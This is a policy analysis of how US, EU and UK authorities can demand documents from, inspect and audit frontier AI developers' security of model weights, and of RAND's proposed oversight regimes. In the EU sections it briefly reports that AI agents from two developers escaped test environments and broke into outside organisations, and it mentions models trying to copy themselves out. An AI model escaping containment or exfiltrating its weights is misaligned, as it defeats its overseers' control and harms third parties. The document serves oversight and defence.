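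Each company could still choose to include weight security in the audit, which would be sensible because some of the same logs show what people and AI agents do on a cluster. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify one method of testing. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually fill the gap. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

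On 4 October the president created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group's charter reportedly includes whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. Clayton said in October that the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

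*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It's not clear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline, because the accord is voluntary and Congress has not given the Force any power to punish anyone. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor without giving the auditor access to its weight storage.

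### Older laws that might reach a developer

The Commerce Department has shown it can stop a developer from providing a model. According to the America First Policy Institute, on 12 June 2026 the department barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, including Americans. Commerce eased the ban on 26 June and lifted it for Fable 5 on 30 June, citing progress on safeguards and on addressing the risk that the models could reach foreign adversaries.

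Commerce used export controls, which govern what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, to ban two Anthropic models. It needed no new law, and it got changes from Anthropic within weeks. But it reportedly acted because users could get around the models' safeguards, so the episode is little evidence of whether Commerce could judge a company's security. The ban also covered only those two models, so it would not have applied to a newer one inside the company.

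Export law could support a more careful approach, because Commerce can demand records related to exports and attach conditions to a licence. It could, for example, let a developer run a model in a foreign data centre only if the site met a security standard and accepted visits. Commerce can also restrict who uses computing power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. These powers would not apply to a developer that kept its weights in the United States and shared them only with Americans.

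The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, may give officials more power. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report the physical and cyber protections for their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act also refers to inspecting a company's premises and property, so a president might be able to claim a right of entry. The act would be a weak basis for a permanent inspectorate because the information has to serve the act's purposes, a company could challenge the demand in court, and Congress has to renew the relevant part of the law from time to time.

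Several regulators of other industries could reach part of a developer's business:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that criminals couldn't steal its models and knew this was false, the FTC might have a case.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2023 that requires listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A theft of weights would probably qualify, but the rule applies after the theft and doesn't cover private companies.
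- Federal bank regulators can examine firms that perform certain services for banks. They might examine the service a developer runs for a bank, but would have little reason to look at its training cluster.

The FTC is probably the most useful of these. In data security settlements, it has required companies to have outside assessors review their security every two years, often for 20 years. But most of those cases involved customers' personal data, and it would be harder to show that the theft of model weights had injured consumers. The FTC also lacks a standard for weight security. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without saying what the company had to do. An order to protect model weights would be easier to defend if it named particular controls, such as the ones RAND lists for SL3.

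Criminal investigators can get a search warrant once they have evidence of a theft. The Justice Department set up a task force on 5 November to keep foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Criminal enforcement could help catch a spy, but investigators can't use it to inspect a developer every year for weak defences.

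### State laws and who checks the security

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's cybersecurity practices for preventing people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission.

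The company has to follow its framework and must not make materially false statements about whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security or provide for inspections of the weights. A developer with poor security could comply by describing its practices accurately in general terms. Developers may also leave out details to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, as long as they explain the omission and keep the full version for five years.

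Suppose a developer promises in its framework that only authorised staff can access a model's weights, but 400 researchers can reach them indirectly through the cluster. The attorney general could sue if this broke the promise, and could subpoena records in an investigation. But someone would first have to suspect a problem, most likely an employee. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations.

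SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company might therefore have no duty under this law to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, which is a large gap for a government that wants to know whether weights are secure.

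New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53. Companies must publish a framework and report serious incidents, but they have only 72 hours to report. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department has long examined banks, including their cybersecurity, so it may be better able to assess the frameworks and reports than most state agencies. But as in California, officials would mainly check what companies have written and reported, and would have no routine way to check the security itself.

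Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of a company's practices, starting in 2028. How much the audit shows about weight security will depend on what the auditor examines. If the auditor only compares the company's practices with its own framework, a company that promised little will pass easily. If the auditor also examines the cluster's settings and a sample of access logs, it could find the 400 researchers. The auditor is a private firm, so state officials would learn only what is in its report.

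As first drafted in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Crowell & Moring report that California has since enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. This could help a regulator avoid the payment card industry's problem with unreliable scanners. But approving auditors does not by itself give a state the power to make a developer open its data centre. The approval process would also need to test for security skills, because someone who is good at auditing a hiring program for bias may know nothing about securing model weights.

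The federal government may try to block some of these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the department would have to persuade a court. The technology industry's main objection is that companies would have to follow many different rules. This objection is reasonable for definitions and reporting deadlines but weaker for security inspections, because a developer with one well-run set of access controls could show every state the same evidence.

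### How voluntary standards worked on the power grid

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that all five developers signed with CAISI without any law forcing them to. A new law might take years, and companies often share more with officials they see as partners than with those who can fine them.

The American power grid relied on a similar arrangement for almost four decades. The industry set up NERC in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the north-east. NERC wrote standards for keeping the grid stable, and power companies agreed to follow them, but NERC had no legal power to enforce them. Most companies had good reasons to cooperate, since blackouts cost them money and angered their customers.

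On 14 August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A US-Canadian task force found that some of the organisations involved had violated NERC's standards. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy, for example, had not warned neighbouring systems about the emergency on its own lines. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for companies that broke them.

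Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The first took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the August 2003 blackout. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008 and gave companies until about 2010 to comply fully.

The history is good evidence against relying on consent alone. The companies knew the standards, had helped to write them and had much to lose, but some still didn't follow them. A company that skipped a precaution saved money at once, while its neighbours bore part of the risk. Similarly, a developer that lets all its researchers access the weights avoids slowing them down, but most of the harm from a stolen model might fall on people who have never done business with the developer.

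The comparison has limits. NERC dealt with hundreds of companies on connected networks, and five developers are easier to track. A developer also loses a very valuable product if someone steals its weights, so it has a stronger reason to protect them than a utility has to warn its neighbours. The history shows that voluntary compliance was uneven before 2007, but not how much safer the grid became afterwards.

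Officials seeking voluntary access to AI developers also have a threat that NERC lacked. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the federal review of new models "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses might face export controls. Anthropic's experience in June makes this believable. But such a threat is a crude way to enforce security. Companies don't know in advance what would satisfy officials, and officials can't judge whether a company's fixes are adequate if they have never inspected its systems. Officials may also hesitate to cut off a model over a fault in its storage settings when hospitals and government agencies use it.

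Consent has been enough for model testing, which gives developers free expert help. A security assessment offers some of the same benefit but may also produce a long list of expensive repairs. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Mitch and colleagues likewise expect security to be uneven if companies regulate themselves, though they note that self-regulation puts no burden on developers. It makes sense to start voluntary assessments now with willing companies, so that officials learn how to do the work while Congress decides whether to make it compulsory. If Congress waits for a major theft and then moves as slowly as it did for the grid, enforceable cybersecurity rules could arrive five or more years after the theft.

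### Federal bills in December 2026

Three main bills would change this, but none has become law. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act as similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would add a clear power to order a halt, although their evaluations concern models.

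The FRONTIER Act would close the gap in California's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, accessing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, altering them or stealing them would count as such an incident even if no one is hurt. The bill's original version would have stopped states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties. According to Broadband Breakfast, the November revision would let stricter state laws stand.

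The bills are unlikely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and lawmakers would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The AI provisions lawmakers were trying to add to the year-end defence bill mainly concerned chip exports.

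### The five powers compared

The table shows what each measure lets officials do about a developer's own security. "By consent" means that the developer can refuse.

| Measure | Set a standard | Demand documents | Enter and inspect | Test systems | Order repairs or a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | By consent | No | Models only, by consent | No |
| June 2026 executive order | No | By consent, about models | No | Models only, by consent | No |
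| NSPM-11 | Only for government systems | By consent | By consent | By consent | Can end government contracts |
| White House Accord | Companies write their own | No | No; companies hire an auditor | No; the auditor may test controls | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Can recommend one | No | No | No | No |
| Export controls | Possibly, as a licence condition | Records related to exports | Possibly, as a licence condition | No | Can stop access by foreigners |
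| Defense Production Act | No | Possibly | Possibly, but untested for AI | No | Not for security faults |
| FTC | Only a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, in an investigation | No routine visits | No | Through a settlement or order |
| California SB 53 | Company writes its own | Published framework and incident reports | No | No | Court fines, but no halt |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | For auditors | By consent | By consent, through an auditor | By consent, through an auditor | No |
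| New York RAISE Act | Company writes its own | Framework and incident reports | No | No | Fines, but no halt |
| Illinois SB 315 | No known standard for weights | Through a private auditor from 2028 | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | No known power to halt |

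## European Union and United Kingdom powers in use

EU officials have several powers that American officials lack. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to secure them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Britain has no equivalent law, so its officials examine frontier models only when developers agree.

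### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer's duties include ensuring adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains.

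The duty therefore applies to the machines as well as the weights. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, lists theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers. Tampering with a training run would come under the recital's more general mention of cyberattacks.

"Adequate" is an outcome-based standard, but the Act doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. One official might be satisfied if a developer can stop criminals, while another might expect it to stop foreign intelligence services. A developer facing a fine would probably contest the meaning of "adequate" first.

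### From a request to a fine

The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission edition), it can demand the records the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. That could include a list of everyone who can read the weights, or a month of access logs. The Commission must give a reason and a deadline with each request.

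If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to *Article 92* in the same edition. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure.

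The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes this power much stronger than it first appears, because the Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. An expert could therefore get an ordinary researcher's account, submit a small program to the cluster and see whether it can open a dummy file stored beside the weights. This would test the claim that only 50 people can read the weights, without a site visit.

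The same regulation creates a security risk by letting the Commission require a developer to switch off logs of Commission officials' access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. An unlogged account that can reach the weights would be useful to a thief because the developer's logs would not show what it did. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log and never giving an unlogged account permission to copy files.

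The regulation doesn't mention simulated attacks, and no court has decided whether developers must allow them. A developer could argue that it must let experts examine its systems but need not let them try to break in. The Commission could reply that access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and that some security claims can't be checked without an attack.

The Commission can request information more easily than it can order security improvements. As originally adopted, Article 93 lets it order a developer to comply with the Act's rules on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but that power does not cover Article 55. The Commission could order better security only after carrying out an evaluation that raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market, but that would not make the weights more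 secure. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The same maximum applies to misleading answers, according to Mondaq, so a developer that lies about its poor security risks a second large fine.

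### Whether officials can enter a data centre

The right to request access to hosting infrastructure could mean a login to the machines or a visit to the building. Article 92 refers to access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools", which fits a login much better than a visit. (An API is a channel through which programs send requests to a model.) Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's rules on evaluations give officials a right to enter premises.

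Another provision of the EU AI Act, *Article 75a*, lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. The Digital Omnibus amendments added the article, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act. Digital Policy Alert gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

But this right covers AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, while the security duty in Article 55 covers the models inside them. According to *Article 75* in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Officials could therefore enter OpenAI's premises in Europe to check whether ChatGPT breaks the rules for AI systems. They couldn't openly begin an inspection to check how well the model's weights are protected. If they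 found evidence of poor protection while they were there, however, they could arguably use it in a case about the model, because Article 75a lets them use what they collect for any purpose of the Act.

Article 75a also covers only premises "located in the Union" that belong to the company under investigation. A developer that rents machines in Frankfurt could say that the building belongs to its cloud provider. The Commission could not inspect a training cluster in Texas on site, even though the Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based. It could still demand remote access to the cluster and fine the developer for refusing, unless the US government forbade the developer to comply.

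Another EU law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, lets national authorities inspect large cloud and data-centre companies on site. The Commission could ask those authorities what they know about a particular data centre. But their inspectors would mainly look at the provider's own security, and might not learn which of a tenant's researchers can open the weight files.

The Commission has no clear right to enter a data centre in the EU to check how well a developer protects its model, and it has no right to enter one outside the EU.

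### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that its security is adequate.

Each signatory writes a security goal that names the attackers it intends to resist. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects given what its models can do. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each company choose the level. A company could therefore try to leave out foreign intelligence services. But a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from them, because security specialists have publicly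 warned about them for years.

The Code also lists measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions multifactor authentication and limits on shared accounts and devices. More specific measures for unreleased weights include:

- a register of every device and place that holds a copy
- encryption in storage and in transit
- regular reviews of who and which programs can reach the weights
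- limits on entry to data centres, with checks for unauthorised people and devices
- background checks on staff who could obtain the weights
- protection against a model that tries to copy itself out
- red-team tests of networks and physical access

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, much as merchants can under the payment card standard. It can also skip the security commitments for a model less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

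The evidence is mostly written. For each new model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report describing the security goal, the measures, and how the measures meet the goal. It must explain any departure from the listed measures, and it gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework. Officials therefore see more than the public does, but only what the company chooses to describe.

The Code covers the theft of model weights more clearly than the Act does. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Secretly copying a model's weights might cause none of these, unless the theft itself counts as harm to property. The Code requires signatories to report serious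 cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. California's law requires a report of such a theft only if someone is injured or killed.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In the last week of August it sent developers two sets of formal questions, one on safety and security and the other on copyright.

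Published accounts disagree about when the Commission sent the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that they were sent "this week". A Commission spokesman confirmed them the same day to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests therefore went out between Monday 24 and Wednesday 26 August. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to that weekend.

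Sources also disagree on how many companies received the questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone, while Borak and Boursorama give a similar figure for the copyright and security questions together. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received the security questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so "more than 30" is most likely the total for both sets.

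Virkkunen also said the questions had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She had told Euractiv in August that the Commission left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months.

On security, the Commission asked how developers protect their physical infrastructure and how they stop people, or AI itself, from stealing the model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

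The companies' answers are not public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was assessing replies from both companies. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models.

By then the Commission had turned to the companies' AI agents, which had broken into outside organisations during the summer. The Indian Express reported that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public. In October the Commission sent the companies further questions, including whether the agents had affected anyone in the EU. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that it planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Those proceedings could reveal much about how the two companies control their agents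 and test environments, but probably less about who can copy their models' weights.

### Models still in the laboratory

The planned case could settle which models the security duty covers. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the agents' escape as a test of whether the Act covers models at that stage, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether it does.

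The companies can argue that the agents were exempt because they were taking part in internal tests. The Commission can reply that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents attacked real organisations. But the Act defines that kind of testing as something a company plans in order to collect data, so it probably doesn't cover an accident. Bloomberg's sources mention a stronger argument, that the companies failed in their duty to assess their models' risks properly. That duty clearly applies to any model already on sale in Europe.

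The exemption could mean that requirements to secure model weights do not cover the unreleased models most worth stealing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so the Commission would probably say that the developer has to protect the model from then on. That argument works for a model that later goes on sale but is much weaker for one that the developer never offers in Europe.

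The US government can also keep a model out of Europe, as it did in June 2026 with export controls on two Anthropic models. Virkkunen replied that Europe was not a security risk (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The Commission can't put much pressure on a developer by threatening to ban a model that Europeans already can't use.

### Waiting for Mythos

The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that by May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access from falling into the wrong hands, its spokesman gave no details.

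Anthropic later offered ENISA access, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen said access would become mandatory where necessary once the AI Office's powers took effect in August. In July the Commission still depended on negotiated access (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

The new powers solve part of this problem, because a developer that refuses access now risks a fine. The Commission still needs a secure place to work and staff with the right expertise. In September, etailment, citing the German news site Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. These environments will help with capability evaluations but won't show how a developer protects its own cluster.

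### What British officials can do by agreement

UK AISI had already tested Mythos while the Commission was still negotiating over it. The institute works under agreements with developers. It is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand documents, enter buildings or order repairs.

This is good evidence that governments can get access faster through developers' consent than through a law, at least before the law's powers take effect. It is weaker evidence that developers would agree to a security assessment. The agreements are also vulnerable to pressure from the US government, as the institute's 17-day loss of access in September 2026 showed.

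A developer is free to invite the institute and the NCSC to examine its cluster. Google DeepMind would be the obvious candidate because it is headquartered in London, although much of the hardware it uses is elsewhere.

An older law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, lets the British government block the purchase of a British AI company or attach conditions, which might include security measures and visits by inspectors. The government can use this power only when somebody buys a company or other asset, so it can't rely on the act for yearly checks.

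### The Cyber Assessment Framework

British officials could use the NCSC's existing Cyber Assessment Framework at an AI developer. The framework has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting the damage. These are divided into 14 principles and about 40 outcomes. For each outcome, the framework describes what an assessor would expect to find if an organisation has achieved it and what would show that it has not. For many outcomes, it also describes partial achievement.

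For the outcome on privileged users, such as system administrators, the assessor might look for separate accounts for administrative work, strong authentication, and regular reviews of who has these rights. An organisation that does all this but never checks what administrators do with their accounts might get only a partial mark. The assessment produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which is more useful than a single grade. A regulator can set a stricter target profile for organisations that face more capable attackers.

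The framework would cover much of what a developer needs at SL2 and SL3, including staff access, suppliers, stored data and monitoring. It has no outcomes specifically for egress limits on weights, confidential computing or the integrity of a training run. An expert could treat the weights as important data and ask how the developer limits their movement, but two assessors might expect quite different limits. The NCSC could fix this with a short supplement for AI developers, based partly on RAND's 262 controls.

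The larger problem is that no British regulator has legal authority to apply the framework to the security of a developer's model weights. The NCSC writes the framework but doesn't enforce it. Regulators of power, water and transport companies use it because British law gives them authority over those companies' network security.

### British rules for data centres

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend these network security rules to data centres. As introduced, it covers sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise operators jointly with the technology ministry. Operators would have to manage security risks, report significant incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours.

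The rules would easily cover a large training cluster in Britain. If each AI chip and its share of the server use 2 kilowatts, a 10-megawatt site can power 5,000 chips. But ten chips can be enough to run one copy of a large model, as in the earlier example, and they would use only 20 kilowatts. A company could therefore keep a copy of the weights in its own server room while using 1/500 of the power at which the rules start to apply.

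The rules would also not cover the developer's own software, because they concern the service that a data centre provides, such as space, power, cooling, connections and physical security. An inspector could check the doors, the cooling controls and the operator's network. If a thief used a researcher's stolen password to copy a tenant's model weights, the data centre's service might not have failed, so its operator might have nothing to report.

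The bill would also let a minister direct a regulated company to act when national security is at risk. The government might be able to use this power to demand stronger protection at AI data centres, but only those in Britain, and most frontier training takes place elsewhere.

### What officials can learn from written answers

The Commission's knowledge of developers' security so far comes mainly from documents and conversations. Written answers are a good way to identify companies with weak security. American health officials, for example, learned from documents alone that many organisations had made negligible efforts to comply. If a developer can't say how many copies of its weights exist, an official can tell that something is wrong without visiting the data centre.

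A good answer proves much less, because a company can't report a weakness it doesn't know about. The federal agency that failed to notice CISA's red team for five months could truthfully have reported that it had detection software and staff to investigate incidents.

Suppose half of all developers have a serious weakness. All the developers without one give a convincing answer, but so do 80 percent of those with one, because they haven't found it. A convincing answer then raises the chance that a developer has no serious weakness from 50 to only 56 percent, while a poor answer lowers it to zero.

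How much officials learn also depends on what they ask for.

| Question | What a written answer can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | The developer's own count and how it made it | Whether other people can reach them through programs |
| How fast can data leave the cluster? | Whether the stated limit is low enough for the size of the weights | Whether a forgotten link avoids the limit |
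| Who protects the building? | Which company is responsible, and for what | Whether the guards follow their instructions |
| What stops an AI agent from copying the weights? | Which permissions agents are supposed to have | What an agent could do by combining them |
| What did the last red team find? | Known routes to the weights and repair dates | Whether the repairs work, and which routes the team missed |

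The last question is probably the most useful. A developer writes its reply to the Commission with lawyers and a possible fine in mind, whereas testers wrote the red-team report to help engineers fix faults. Officials should ask for reports, logs and settings that existed before the request, because these are harder to tailor to the question. Article 91 appears broad enough to allow this.

The Commission could also compare the replies. If eight of ten developers limit outbound data from their research clusters and two don't, it could ask those two why. It could then choose one important claim from each developer and use Article 92 to check it with a researcher's account. If developers knew that officials would test at least one claim, but not which, they would have good reason to check all of them before replying.

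## Who should carry out the assessment

An official who doubts a developer's written answers has to send somebody to check them. That could be a government inspector, a private auditor, a red team from an intelligence agency, or an evaluator already based at the company. How well the check works depends on who sets the standard, who sees the evidence, who tests the defences and who can make the developer fix any weaknesses.

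Mitch and colleagues at RAND sketched four ways of dividing these jobs in the United States. In three of them somebody enforces a common standard, while the fourth relies on cooperation.

### A mandatory federal regime

Under the strictest option, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator within the Commerce Department. The regulator would set security requirements, inspect developers and penalise them. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions and set the compute thresholds that sort developers into tiers.

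| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 10^26 FLOP | A security plan against state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | A security plan for baseline controls, yearly audits |
| 3 | Under 10^23 FLOP | Registration, baseline controls, self-certification |

These thresholds are only illustrative, and the lowest is very low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of GPT-2 (2019) at about 2 × 10^21. GPT-4 would be in the middle tier, and even a model as weak as GPT-2 would need registration and baseline controls. A regulator concerned with theft could drop the lowest tier, much as the EU's Code of Practice exempts models weaker than those anyone can download.

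Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. Every quarter, they would also report lesser incidents, such as failed break-ins, and how quickly staff detected them. Inspectors would visit sites, interview everyone from engineers to executives, and compare the security plan with daily practice. The NSA or CISA would carry out the penetration tests and give the regulator the results. Employees could report violations in confidence, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

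A developer might get 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days to fix a moderate one, and would be fined if it failed. Fines would rise from $100,000 for lapses such as late incident reports to $10 million for repeatedly failing to implement core controls. For systemic failures or wilful negligence, they would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the fault remained.

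Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, for example 2 percent. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days of daily fines. But a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, might have almost no revenue, so its cap would be close to zero. The regulator could then threaten it only with bad publicity or a halt to its work.

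### Authorisation for federal use

The second option needs no act of Congress. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and procurement officials would write it into federal purchasing rules. The office that runs FedRAMP would set requirements for developers that want to sell AI to federal agencies. Each developer would choose an accredited private assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorisation that might last two years. If a developer failed to fix a fault, the FedRAMP office could suspend or revoke its authorisation.

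The requirements would depend on the data the model handles. A model that handles personnel records would need protection at SL1 to SL3, one used in law enforcement would need SL4, and one that analyses secret intelligence would need SL5. If the outside estimates of their security are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could qualify only for the lowest category, and no developer could qualify for the highest. An agency that wanted a model for secret work would have to do without one or grant a waiver.

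RAND's security levels also fit this option badly, because RAND designed them to prevent theft and the option is mainly meant to keep anyone from tampering with models the government relies on. The office would have to add requirements for the integrity of training runs.

### Industry certification

In the third option, developers would set up a consortium to write a security standard. Accredited private auditors would check each member, and a consortium committee would review the results and decide whether to certify that member. Government officials could attend the consortium's main committees but not vote. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. A member that refused to fix a fault could lose its certificate, and the consortium would publish the reason.

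Industry experts may know which measures give the most protection for the money, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. But Mitch and colleagues found that enforcement in the industry-led regimes they studied still depended on government-authorised powers, which no AI consortium has.

The small number of frontier developers makes certification even harder. Competitors on the committee would read about each other's weaknesses. They might also be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, or harsh to hurt a rival. The consortium could reduce these problems by letting only independent security experts see the evidence.

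### Voluntary cooperation

Under the last option, developers would regulate themselves with government help. NIST would write standards, intelligence agencies would share warnings, and officials would offer red teams and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving developers a single point of contact, because interviewees found the number of agencies confusing.

They also want the agencies to ask developers what information they need. One industry expert said officials share too much technical detail that companies can find on their own, and too few assessments that executives could use to decide how much to spend on security. A short declassified extract, known as a tearline, can describe a threat without revealing how the government learned of it. Such extracts would be useful, but nobody would have to act on them.

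### How RAND's researchers rated the options

Mitch and colleagues rated each option on three criteria.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal regime | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

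These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of the proposed regimes exists and there were no results to measure. They are not entirely consistent. In the ratings above, industry certification is better than federal authorisation at limiting the burden, but a later table in the same study shows both burdens as moderate.

The high rating for compliance under a mandatory regime also depends on the regulator having enough staff. The American health department's audits also had a legal basis, but they still stopped. A law that covered every developer but funded only two inspectors might achieve less than a well-funded voluntary programme.

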